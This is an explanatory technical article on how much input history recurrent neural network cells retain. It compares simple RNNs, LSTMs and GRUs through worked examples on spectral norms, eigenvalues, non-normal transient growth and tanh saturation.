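# How much input history a recurrent cell retains: memory decay in simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs

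## What is the memory of a recurrent cell?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, audio or sensor readings, one element at a time. After each element it updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, which is all it carries forward. The state has a fixed size, so a network with 200 numbers in its state uses the same 200 to represent a past of ten elements or ten thousand. How much of the past the state retains, and for how many steps, depends on the rule that computes the next state from the old state and the new input.

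That rule is the recurrent cell. The three best-known cells are the simple RNN, which Jeffrey Elman described in 1990; the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997; and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2014. Transformers, which process a whole sequence at once, have since replaced these cells in most of their uses. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) describe a resurgence of interest in recurrence. They attribute it partly to faster algorithms and partly to evidence that transformers are less expressive than general recurrent networks at tracking a state over sequences of unbounded length.

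Published figures for how long a cell retains its input vary widely. Su and Kuo (2018), in *On Extended Long Short-term Memory and Dependent Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Network*, cite a report that a simple RNN memorises sequences of three to five elements and an LSTM sequences of more than 1,000. Such figures are hard to interpret without a definition of memorising.

### From a loop to a sum

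The smallest possible recurrent cell has a single number as its state:

```
hₜ = w·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ
```

Here t counts the steps, xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state after that step, w is the weight on the old state and u the weight on the input. Set w = 0.5 and u = 1, start from h₀ = 0, and feed in the sequence 8, 2, 1:

```
h₁ = 0.5 × 0 + 8 = 8
h₂ = 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6
h₃ = 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4
```

Substituting each line into the next removes the intermediate states:

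```
h₃ = 0.5² × 8  +  0.5 × 2  +  1  =  2 + 1 + 1
```

The loop has turned into a chain of three copies of the cell, each handing its state to the next. This is unrolling (or unfolding) through time, and the lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) introduce it with the same case of one hidden neuron, one input and one output. The unrolled chain looks like a deep network with one layer per step. Su and Kuo (2022), in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Their Memory Behavior*, warn against taking that likeness too far, because the layers of an ordinary deep network each have their own weights, whereas every copy in the chain has the same ones. For memory this is the decisive fact. The 8 has passed through the factor 0.5 twice, and an input n steps back passes through it n times. The number n is the lag. Written out for any length of sequence, the state is

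```
hₜ = Σₖ wᵗ⁻ᵏ · u · xₖ        (k from 1 to t; the lag is n = t − k)
```

### The three cells in one notation

Practical cells have many state components, so h and x become vectors and the weights become matrices. The simple RNN is then

```
hₜ = φ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)
```

W is the recurrent weight matrix, U the input matrix and b a constant vector, the bias. The activation function φ acts on each component separately. It is usually the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Su and Kuo analyse a slightly different version, in which the recurrence itself is linear and the squeezing happens only on the way out:

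```
cₜ = W cₜ₋₁ + U xₜ
hₜ = φ(cₜ)
```

They choose it to keep the algebra tractable, but it is a real restriction because it removes the nonlinearity from the recurrence.

An LSTM carries two vectors, a cell state c and an output h:

```
fₜ = σ(W_f hₜ₋₁ + U_f xₜ + b_f)         forget gate
iₜ = σ(W_i hₜ₋₁ + U_i xₜ + b_i)         input gate
oₜ = σ(W_o hₜ₋₁ + U_o xₜ + b_o)         output gate
c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c hₜ₋₁ + U_c xₜ + b_c)      candidate
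cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ
hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)
```

The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication component by component. The forget gate sets the fraction of each old cell-state component that stays. The input gate scales the new candidate before the addition. The output gate scales what the rest of the network receives. The evidence does not fully support the functions these names suggest. In their survey, Su and Kuo write that the functions of the gates are still debatable, and they cite experiments in which an LSTM without an output gate did equally well in many cases.

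A GRU makes do with one vector, which is both state and output:

```
zₜ = σ(W_z hₜ₋₁ + U_z xₜ + b_z)             update gate
rₜ = σ(W_r hₜ₋₁ + U_r xₜ + b_r)             reset gate
h̃ₜ = tanh(W_h (rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + U_h xₜ + b_h)   candidate
hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ
```

The update gate z makes each component of the new state a weighted average of its old value and the candidate. The reset gate scales the old state before it enters the candidate. In this notation, which Su and Kuo also use, z multiplies the old state, so a z near 1 keeps the old value. Other authors swap the roles. In *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Li (2023) multiply the old state by 1 − z, so a z near 1 replaces the old value with the candidate.

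### Norms, eigenvalues and Jacobians

When the state is a vector, we can measure how much is left by its norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Multiplying by a matrix W changes a vector's length by an amount that depends on the vector's direction. In the plane, the vectors of length 1 form a circle, and multiplying them by W turns the circle into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes are the singular values of W. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, ‖W‖. One step can multiply a vector's length by at most this factor.

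The eigenvalues of W describe the effect of multiplying by W repeatedly. An eigenvector v is a direction that W only stretches or shrinks, so Wv = λv, where the factor λ is the eigenvalue. After n steps, v has been multiplied by λⁿ. Eigenvalues can be complex, and then the state rotates as it grows or shrinks. The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, called the spectral radius, determines the long-run growth or decay of the powers of W.

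The spectral norm and the spectral radius can differ considerably. The matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5 but a spectral norm of 1.21. The norm is 1.06 for its square, 0.77 for its cube and 0.02 for its tenth power. A vector stored in such a network may get longer for a step or two before it fades. A spectral norm below 1 prevents this growth, so the norm gives the simplest bound on decay, though often a loose one.

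In a nonlinear cell no single matrix describes a step, because the amount of stretching depends on where the state currently is. The Jacobian takes the place of W. It is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which component i of hₜ changes when component j of hₜ₋₁ changes slightly. For the simple RNN the Jacobian is

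```
Jₜ = Dₜ W
```

where Dₜ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of φ at step t. A linear cell has slopes of 1 everywhere, and the Jacobian is W itself. For tanh the slope is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 at both ends, so every step multiplies W by something no larger than 1. The chain rule of calculus then strings the steps together:

```
∂hₜ/∂xₖ = Jₜ · Jₜ₋₁ · … · Jₖ₊₁ · ∂hₖ/∂xₖ
```

One more step of lag adds one more Jacobian to the product.

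### Su and Kuo's definition

Su and Kuo (2018) define a cell's memory as a function that maps the earlier elements of a sequence to the current output, and the 2022 survey repeats this definition. Su and Kuo add that memory includes both whether an element can affect the output and how the mapping takes place.

The scalar cell shows why the addition matters. If w changes from 0.5 to 1, the state becomes a running total. The sequence 8, 2, 1 now gives 11, and every element contributes at full strength, however old it is. Judged only by whether elements reach the final state, this cell has perfect memory. But 1, 2, 8 also gives 11, as does any other ordering, so the state holds no information about the order of the elements. With w = 0.5, older elements shrink, and the two orderings give 4 and 9.25. A count of how many steps an element survives would rank the running total above the shrinking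 sum, even though the running total loses the order.

The definition also applies to a network whose weights are fixed, and Su and Kuo use this to distinguish memory from the gradient problems that arise in training. However, the definition does not quantify memory. Any cell whose output depends on earlier inputs has memory in this sense, whether strong or weak, so comparing cells at a lag of 50 requires a way to determine one element's influence from the function.

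### Three ways to measure influence

In the earlier example with w = 0.5 and the sequence 8, 2, 1, the state is 4 after the last input. How much does the 8 still affect the state at that point, two steps after it arrived?

One answer is already in the unrolled sum. The term that belongs to the 8 is w²·u·x₁ = 0.25 × 8 = 2. In a linear cell with a vector state the corresponding term is Wⁿ U xₖ. Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, works with the weights in front of the inputs: a linear state with transition matrix A, input vector v and readout vector u gives the input n steps back the weight uᵀAⁿv, and the list of these weights is the model's memory kernel. The LSTM's cell state unrolls into a sum too, if it starts from zero:

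```
cₜ = Σₖ (fₜ ⊙ fₜ₋₁ ⊙ … ⊙ fₖ₊₁) ⊙ iₖ ⊙ c̃ₖ
```

Su and Kuo call the k-th term the memory response to input k. Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, also treat the cell state as a weighted sum, where each weight is the product of one input gate and every later forget gate. The sum can be divided in more than one way. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, first credit each word with the change in tanh(c) when the network processes it. They note that this score ignores how later forget gates affect the word's contribution, and add an alternative that includes the gate products. Only this second score is suitable for studying memory.

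The second measure is the derivative. In the scalar cell ∂h₃/∂x₁ = w²·u = 0.25, so raising the 8 by 0.01 would raise the final state by 0.0025. In *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Alex Graves calls the full array of such derivatives, one for each output, input and pair of time steps, the sequential Jacobian. He plots slices of it to see which parts of a sequence an output depends on. Dobson and Ragni plot the norm of ∂h_T/∂xₜ, where T is the last step, and call it the contribution norm. In an untrained simple RNN with 200 state components, run for 100 steps, a few recent inputs accounted for nearly all of the total norm. After training on a task that requires adding two marked numbers, which the network failed to learn, the norms were steady for about the last ten inputs and rose sharply for earlier ones, so sensitivity need not fall with the lag.

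The derivative is the rate at which the final state changes with an input, and multiplying it by the input gives that input's contribution. The 8 has a derivative of 0.25, so it contributes 0.25 × 8 = 2 to the final state, the same as its unrolled term. The final 1 has a larger derivative, 1, but contributes only 1. Graves warns against treating sensitivity as importance, because an output can be highly sensitive to an input that never changes in the data, such as the silence at the start of every recording, and so carries no useful information. In a handwriting network, the derivatives were larger for the pen's horizontal position than for its vertical position because the normalised horizontal input varied less, so the larger derivatives don't necessarily mean that the network made more use of the horizontal position.

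The remaining measure, and the most literal, is how far the output moves when the input is replaced and the network is run again. Replacing 8 with 0 in the sequence 8, 2, 1 lowers the final output from 4 to 2, a change of 2. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) study this procedure in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. It is called occlusion in image recognition, where a grey patch covers part of the picture. Its drawback is that the result depends on the replacement someone chooses. Replacing 8 with 2 instead of 0 gives a change of 1.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs. It lists a vector of zeros, the population average and a random draw from the training data among the common choices, and concludes that no method is free of such assumptions.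 The choice is awkward for words, since a vector of zeros may not correspond to any word.

In the linear cell, all three methods give 2 when the replacement is zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that multiplying the derivative by the input gives the same result as replacing the input with zero whenever the model is linear. In the scalar cell, both equal the unrolled term w²·u·x₁.

### Why the measures part in a nonlinear cell

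With tanh back in the loop, the update becomes hₜ = tanh(0.5·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ). If two zeros follow the first input, that input's influence on h₃ now depends on its size as well as on how many steps ago it arrived.

| Measure of influence on h₃ | Linear cell, x₁ = 8 | tanh cell, x₁ = 0.1 | tanh cell, x₁ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in the unrolled sum | 2 | no such term | no such term |
| Derivative times input | 2 | 0.0247 | 0.0000007 |
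| Change when 0 replaces the input | 2 | 0.0249 | 0.227 |

The tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs, so the state no longer splits into one piece per input and there is no unrolled term. The derivative and the replacement can still be computed. For the small input they agree to within one per cent, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. For the large input they differ by a factor of more than 300,000. The tanh curve is practically flat at 8, so a small change to the input barely changes the state, but removing the input takes the state from 0.227 to 0.

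Ancona and colleagues show algebraically why the two calculations differ. The effect of replacing an input with zero equals the input times the average derivative between zero and its actual value, whereas the other calculation uses the derivative only at the actual value. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) likewise argue that gradients in general saturate at the actual input and so misstate how much a feature matters.

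Because of saturation, an input can leave a lasting trace by one measure and a fading one by the other. In the cell hₜ = tanh(2·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), a state at exactly zero stays there as long as the inputs are zero. A single input of 1 pushes the state to 0.76, then without further input to 0.91, 0.95 and on towards a resting value of 0.957. The difference between the states with and without that input never fades, but the derivative does, because near the resting value each further step multiplies it by about 0.17. The cell retains the fact that a positive input came but loses its exact size. The right measure depends on whether the task needs the size or only the fact that the input came.

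Gates create another gap between an input's term in the unrolled sum and its effect on the state, because they multiply one function of the inputs by another. Suppose one component of an LSTM's cell state is 1, and the next input writes nothing but lowers the forget gate to 0.02, so the state drops to 0.02. This input's own term in the sum is zero. Yet a neutral input that left the forget gate at 0.98 would have left the state at 0.98, a difference of 0.96. Each term measures what its input wrote and how much of that later gates let through, so an input's effect on the gates appears in the terms of other inputs. Su and Kuo's survey describes trained forget gates that close in this way at a signal marking the end of a sequence.

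Products also make it harder to separate the effects of several inputs. Ancona and colleagues use the function max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂) to show how one attribution method fails. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, its value is 4. Setting either input to zero reduces it to 0, so each input appears to account for all 4, and the two effects add up to 8. When two inputs carry the same information, their effects add up to too little, because removing either one changes little while the other remains. Replacing one input at a time is therefore a fair measure of a single element's marginal effect at a given lag, but these effects need not add up to the influence of the whole history.

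### A test input for nonlinear systems

All these measurements depend on the particular sequence. To get a property of the system instead, Wang and colleagues feed it a standard test signal, an input that is zero until time 0 and then stays at a constant value x. Their memory function is the speed at which the output is still changing at time t, divided by the size of x, at whichever x makes this ratio largest:

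```
M(t) = sup over x ≠ 0 of  |d/dt yₜ| / |x|
```

The definition is in continuous time, but the idea carries over to the scalar cell. With w = 0.5, u = 1 and a constant input of 1, the states are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The increments are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which are the weights that the unrolled sum gives to inputs at lags 0, 1, 2 and 3. The increments of the step response therefore give the memory kernel of a linear system, and the definition also applies to systems that have no such kernel. Wang and Xue (2023), in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, note that finite differences are enough to evaluate this memory on a model.

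Some test signals can make a system with no memory appear to have it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a system that copies its current input to the output. If the input shrinks as 1/t, so does the output, which looks like slowly fading memory. A step input avoids this problem because it changes suddenly at a known time. They also consider a single pulse and a constant input that switches off at time 0. In the linear case, all three give the same function. For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from experiments on randomly initialised recurrent networks, where the step and pulse gave curves with the same general shape.

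That match does not extend to every network. In the cell with w = 2 and tanh, a constant input of 1 produces increments of 0.76, 0.23, 0.008 and 0.0002, so the memory seems to vanish almost at once at this step size, even though a pulse of the same size changes the state permanently. Taking the largest ratio over all step sizes guards against this error, because the cell takes a very long time to settle after a very small step. Measuring at a few convenient step sizes does not guard against it. The choice of x also matters in trained networks. Wang and colleagues tested an LSTM trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, using a single repeated word as the constant input. The memory function decayed exponentially for "good" and "bad" but much more slowly for "ha".

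## How fast does a linear simple RNN forget?

In a linear simple RNN, we can calculate exactly how much of an old input remains. Su and Kuo begin their analysis with this cell, whose update cₜ = W cₜ₋₁ + U xₜ unrolls into

```
cₜ = Wᵗ c₀ + Σₖ Wᵗ⁻ᵏ U xₖ        (k from 1 to t)
```

The state usually starts at c₀ = 0, which removes the term in front of the sum. An input xₖ at lag n contributes Wⁿ U xₖ, and later inputs add their own terms without changing this one. The cell therefore forgets as fast as the powers of W shrink.

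### Su and Kuo's bound

Since the spectral norm ‖W‖ limits the stretch in one step, n steps can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most ‖W‖ⁿ:

```
|Wⁿ U xₖ| ≤ ‖W‖ⁿ · |U xₖ|
```

Su and Kuo assume ‖W‖ < 1 and conclude that the memory of a simple RNN "decays at least exponentially" with the lag. An input's contribution shrinks at least as fast as ‖W‖ⁿ. The bound also applies to the output. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so removing an input can't change φ(cₜ) by more than it changes cₜ.

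With a single state component, the two sides are equal. For w = 0.9, the half-life is the n that solves 0.9ⁿ = 0.5, which is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 steps. After 10 steps, 35% of the contribution is left, and after 50 steps, 0.5%. Other weights give very different time scales.

| Weight w | Half-life in steps | Left after 10 steps | Left after 50 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
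| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The decay is exponential in every row, but exponential decay doesn't necessarily make a memory short. A weight of 0.999 leaves 90% of an input after 100 steps. A half-life describes only the fraction of an input that remains, so an input's contribution also depends on its original size. With w = 0.9, an input of 200 from 50 steps ago contributes about as much as an input of 1 that has just arrived.

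Training determines w and doesn't always produce a long memory. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated the training of a scalar linear cell on sequences of 20 steps. The target depended on past inputs with an importance that fell by a factor of 0.6 per step. When the inputs were uncorrelated over time, w settled at 0.6, as expected. When neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.3, it settled at 0.41, because each input already carried some information about the one before. At a correlation of 0.9, it settled at −0.5. A negative weight flips the sign of a contribution at every step, so this cell responds to changes in the input. Its contributions still halve in size with each step, because the decay depends only on the absolute value of w.

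### From the spectral norm to the spectral radius

When the hidden state has more than one component, ‖W‖ⁿ is an upper bound that most inputs never reach. For example, the diagonal matrix W = diag(0.9, 0.2) has a spectral norm of 0.9. An input that U maps to the first component decays exactly as the bound allows. An input that U maps to the second component shrinks by 80% per step, so after ten steps one ten-millionth of it remains, while the bound is 35%. The cell has two half-lives, and which one applies to an input depends on the component U maps it to.

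A spectral norm below 1 is sufficient for decay but not necessary. The earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) has a norm above 1, and its powers still go to zero. The norm of Wⁿ can equal ‖W‖ⁿ only if W maps the direction it stretches most to a direction it also stretches most, which this matrix does not do.

The exact condition involves the spectral radius, ρ. Since W multiplies an eigenvector by its eigenvalue at every step, ‖Wⁿ‖ can never be smaller than ρⁿ. This puts the true value between two limits:

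```
ρⁿ ≤ ‖Wⁿ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ⁿ
```

Gelfand's formula settles which of the two limits governs the long run:

```
‖Wⁿ‖^(1/n) → ρ        as n → ∞
```

The left-hand side is the average scaling factor per step over n steps, for the direction that retains the most. If ρ is below 1, every input eventually fades, whatever the spectral norm. If ρ is 1 or more, some direction in the state doesn't fade.

*Echo State Networks with Self-Normalizing Activations on the Hyper-Sphere* (2019) defines the memory of a linear network at lag n as ρⁿ. By that definition, memory doesn't depend on the input signal and is longest when ρ is close to 1. This is right in the long run but can be badly wrong at lags of 10 or 50 steps.

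### Growth before decay

Consider the matrix

```
W = | 0.9   5  |
    |  0   0.9 |
```

Both of its eigenvalues are 0.9, so ρ = 0.9, the same as for the scalar cell with a half-life of 6.6 steps. Its spectral norm is 5.16, which puts it outside the case that Su and Kuo consider. Its powers are

```
Wⁿ = | 0.9ⁿ   5n·0.9ⁿ⁻¹ |
     |  0       0.9ⁿ    |
```

Lakoba, in *Non-diagonalizable matrices*, derives this pattern for any numbers in place of 0.9 and 5. The upper-right entry is how much a unit input to the second component contributes to the first after n steps. At every step, each component keeps 0.9 of its value, and the second also passes 5 times its value to the first. The input can cross over at any one of the n steps, and each of these n routes multiplies it once by 5 and n − 1 times by 0.9, so the routes add up to 5n·0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

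At short lags, the growth of the factor n outweighs the decay of the power of 0.9, so the entry rises from 5 after one step to 9 after two and 16.4 after five. It reaches its maximum of 19.4 at steps 9 and 10, then falls to 1.4 at step 50 and 0.015 at step 100.

| Lag n | Lower limit ρⁿ | True value ‖Wⁿ‖ | Upper limit ‖W‖ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9.1 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 19.4 | 13 million |
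| 50 | 0.005 | 1.4 | 4 × 10³⁵ |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.015 | 2 × 10⁷¹ |

At lag 10, the limit from the spectral radius is too low by a factor of 56 and the limit from the spectral norm is too high by a factor of nearly 700,000, so neither is a useful estimate. Gelfand's formula holds for this matrix, but convergence is slow. The average factor per step is 1.34 over 10 steps, 0.96 over 100 and 0.91 over 1,000. A single half-life no longer describes the decay, because the first halving after the peak takes about 16 steps, the next takes about 10, and later ones approach 6.6.

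By contrast, an input that arrives in the first component decays as 0.9ⁿ, because nothing flows from the first component to the second. The same network can therefore amplify one input for ten steps while another decays from the start.

The height of this peak depends on the units of the state. If we measure the first component in units 50 times as large, its values shrink by a factor of 50, the 5 in the matrix becomes 0.1, and the spectral norm drops to 0.95. The eigenvalues stay at 0.9, and the timing of the peak doesn't change either, because n·0.9ⁿ⁻¹ is largest at steps 9 and 10 whatever constant multiplies it. A readout of the first component will therefore respond most strongly to inputs from nine or ten steps back, in any units.

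A weaker form of Su and Kuo's argument also holds after the change of units. In the new units the norm is below 1, so their bound applies. Converting back to the old units multiplies the bound by at most 50, so ‖Wⁿ‖ ≤ 50 × 0.95ⁿ. Whenever ρ is below 1, some change of coordinates brings the norm below 1. Every such linear RNN therefore eventually forgets at least exponentially, but the constant in front can be large, and it determines what happens at moderate lags.

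### Normal and non-normal matrices

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A real matrix W is normal exactly when W Wᵀ = Wᵀ W, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Symmetric matrices and rotations are normal. The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so its spectral norm equals its spectral radius and the two limits on ‖Wⁿ‖ are equal. Su and Kuo's bound is then exact for the direction that decays most slowly.

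All other matrices are non-normal. The powers of a non-normal matrix may grow for a while even if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, which is called transient growth (University of Oxford, *Pseudospectra Introduction*). *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (Kerg, Goyette and colleagues, 2019) compares a normal and a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues. The two affect an input equivalently in the long term but can differ greatly in the short term.

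The growth comes from eigenvectors that point in almost the same direction. Change the lower 0.9 in the example to 0.91. The eigenvectors are now (1, 0) and (500, 1), which are nearly parallel, and an input of (0, 1) is the difference of two long vectors:

```
(0, 1) = (500, 1) − 500 × (1, 0)
```

At the start the two 500s cancel. Each vector then shrinks by its own factor, 0.91 or 0.9 per step, so they no longer cancel fully. After ten steps the first component is 500 × (0.91¹⁰ − 0.9¹⁰) = 20.4. The total has grown even though both vectors have shrunk. The result is close to the 19.4 of the original matrix, whose two eigenvalues are exactly equal. Any rounding error would destroy that equality, but as Lakoba points out, matrices close to this special case keep many of its properties.

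The most extreme example is a chain, in which each component passes its value to the next and keeps nothing. All the eigenvalues of a chain are zero, so ρⁿ is zero from the first step on. But with 100 components and a weight of 1 on each link, an input entering at the head of the chain is still at full strength 99 steps later. At step 100 it is completely gone. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, initialized networks as chains before training, with link weights from 0.99 to 1.05. With a weight of 1.05, an input is 125 times its original size when it reaches the end of a 100-component chain.

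### Non-normality in trained networks

The distinction matters in practice because the available measurements suggest that most trained recurrent matrices are not close to normal. Orhan and Pitkow trained simple RNNs from orthogonal starting matrices, which are normal, and measured the outcome with Henrici's index. This index is the square root of the difference between the sum of squared entries and the sum of squared absolute eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 5 for the two-by-two example above. After successful training from random orthogonal matrices, it averaged 2.74 on a task that requires adding two marked numbers from a sequence of 750, and 2.72 on a task that presents images of digits one pixel at a time in scrambled order. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* also found non-normal matrices in networks trained on timing and decision tasks, to a degree that varied with the starting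 weights.

The task also affects the matrix a network learns. Kerg and colleagues designed a network whose matrix can be normal or non-normal, and trained it on two problems. When the network had to store ten symbols and reproduce them after a delay of 200 steps, the matrix stayed practically normal, with an average eigenvalue size of about 1. When it had to predict the next character in English text, the matrix became clearly non-normal, with an average eigenvalue size of 0.958. An eigenvalue of that size corresponds to a half-life of 16 steps, but in a non-normal matrix this describes only the late part of the decay. These networks also apply a nonlinear function at every step, so their weight matrix alone doesn't determine how long an input lasts.

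A non-normal matrix doesn't amplify every disturbance. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) examines networks that apply the same recurrent operator many times to solve problems such as Sudoku. In the successful networks, the largest singular value was 4 to 5.4 times the spectral radius, which was below 1. Random disturbances still shrank from the first step, because only a small set of directions allowed growth and a random vector has little of its length in them. A test with random inputs could therefore miss the transient growth.

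### Must a lasting memory explode?

Su and Kuo use the bound to argue that an LSTM can remember for longer than any simple RNN. In an LSTM, a product of forget gates replaces Wⁿ, and this product never exceeds 1. A simple RNN with ‖Wⁿ‖ ≥ 1 at every lag n would therefore match the LSTM. Su and Kuo grant that such a W exists but argue that it would easily lead to "memory explosion". Their argument uses W's smallest singular value, σ_min, which is the smallest factor by which W can scale a vector's length in one step. Since ‖Wⁿ‖ is at least σ_minⁿ, they require σ_min ≥ 1 and conclude that the memory then grows exponentially.

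Both steps of this argument fail. A σ_min of at least 1 guarantees that ‖Wⁿ‖ ≥ 1, but ‖Wⁿ‖ can stay at 1 even when σ_min is below 1. The matrix diag(1, 0.5), for example, has a σ_min of 0.5. It leaves the first component of the state unchanged and halves the second at every step, so ‖Wⁿ‖ is exactly 1 at every lag.

Nor does σ_min ≥ 1 imply growth, because 1ⁿ is 1. Growth follows only if σ_min is strictly greater than 1. Orthogonal matrices, which are rotations and reflections, satisfy WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. For any vector v,

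```
|Wv|² = vᵀ Wᵀ W v = vᵀ v = |v|²
```

All singular values are 1, so every contribution keeps its length for as long as the network runs. A quarter turn in the plane, for example, carries the input (1, 0) to (0, 1), then to (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). An input from four steps ago then points in the same direction as a new one, and the two add up to a single number. The state can therefore hold only a limited number of inputs, even without decay.

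A lasting memory doesn't require an orthogonal matrix either. The matrix with rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0) has singular values of 2 and 0.5. Applying it twice reverses the sign of any vector, and applying it four times restores the original, so no direction decays or explodes, although the upper limit ‖W‖ⁿ doubles with every step. Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, studies the general class of such matrices, which are orthogonal matrices in stretched coordinates. Over 4,096 steps, networks with 32 components and orthogonal matrices had a largest gain of 1.00. For the stretched versions, the typical largest gain ranged from 1.8 to 69, depending on how strongly the coordinates were stretched. The gain of a stretched network can't exceed the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch of its coordinates, no matter how long it runs. That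 ratio was 100 for the networks with a typical largest gain of 69.

Lee's analysis also shows that noise can obscure an input even when the input's contribution keeps its length. Suppose random noise of variance 1 enters every component at every step. An orthogonal matrix preserves the old noise as well as the old inputs, so after n steps each component contains noise of variance n. The input hasn't shrunk, but its squared size relative to the noise has fallen to 1/n of what it was. This ratio falls far more slowly than it would under exponential decay, but it still approaches zero.

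Su and Kuo also hold the simple RNN to a stricter standard than the comparison requires. If an LSTM's forget gates never rise above 0.99, a simple RNN with W = 0.995·I retains its inputs longer, and its spectral norm is still below 1. An LSTM with large enough gates can in turn outlast any simple RNN whose norm is below 1, so the comparison favors neither cell. The real difference is that a forget gate can change from one step to the next, whereas W is the same at every step.

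The state can grow without limit even when the powers of W do not. With W = I, a constant input adds the same amount at every step, so the total keeps rising. If W is a quarter-turn rotation instead, a constant input does not cause this growth, because any four successive contributions cancel. Su and Kuo's survey describes the same problem in the original LSTM, which had no forget gate. Repeated symbols drove the cell state steadily up or down until its tanh output stuck at 1 or −1.

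Explosion is the stronger practical warning. After 1,000 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.99 leaves 0.004% of a contribution, while an eigenvalue of 1.01 multiplies it by 21,000. Even an eigenvalue of exactly 1 isn't always safe. If both 0.9s in the example above become 1, the corner entry is 5n, which grows linearly without limit. *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (2025) finds that, under a standard scheme for drawing random starting weights, the spectral radius approaches 1 from above as the network gets larger. The state of a linear recurrence then explodes on sequences only somewhat longer than the square root of the number of state components. A linear RNN with a long memory therefore needs either a constraint on W, as in orthogonal and unitary designs, or training that keeps the spectral radius very close to 1.

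## Does a nonlinear simple RNN forget in the same way?

Once tanh is back in the recurrence, the powers of W no longer determine how much of an old input remains. Each step still multiplies a small disturbance by a matrix, the Jacobian Jₜ = Dₜ W, but this matrix changes with the state. Where tanh has the value h, its slope is 1 − h², so

```
Dₜ = diag(1 − hₜ,₁², …, 1 − hₜ,N²)
```

and row i of W shrinks by the slope of unit i. A unit at 0 leaves its row unchanged. At 0.9 the row keeps 19% of its size, and at 0.99 only 2%.

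### Contraction

The Jacobian covers only infinitesimal disturbances, but a similar formula holds for differences of any size. Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, compare two copies of a network that receive the same inputs but start in different states, h and h′. The mean value theorem, applied to each unit, gives

```
hₜ − h′ₜ = Lₜ W (hₜ₋₁ − h′ₜ₋₁)
```

Lₜ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each unit is the average slope of tanh between the values the two copies feed into that unit's tanh. These averages lie between 0 and 1, so Lₜ can't lengthen a vector, and each step multiplies the distance between the copies by at most ‖W‖. If ‖W‖ < 1, the network contracts, whatever the input.

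Inputs that differ add to the distance. Singh and Raman (2025), in *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models*, give a bound for contracting systems in general, which for the simple RNN becomes

```
|hₜ − h′ₜ| ≤ ‖W‖ᵗ · |h₀ − h′₀|  +  Σₖ ‖W‖ᵗ⁻ᵏ · ‖U‖ · |xₖ − x′ₖ|
```

Changing a single input at lag n therefore moves the state by at most ‖W‖ⁿ·‖U‖ times the size of the change. Su and Kuo derived the same bound for a linear recurrence, so when ‖W‖ < 1, an input's influence decays at least exponentially with or without the nonlinearity.

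Saturation makes small differences fade faster than the bound requires. An example is a single unit with w = 0.9 whose input stays constant until its state settles.

| Constant input | Resting state | Slope of tanh | Factor per step | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.3 |

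An input of only 0.1 cuts the half-life by almost three quarters. How long the cell remembers therefore depends on its input as well as its weight, and a network that receives strong inputs can forget far faster than one would expect from its weight matrix alone.

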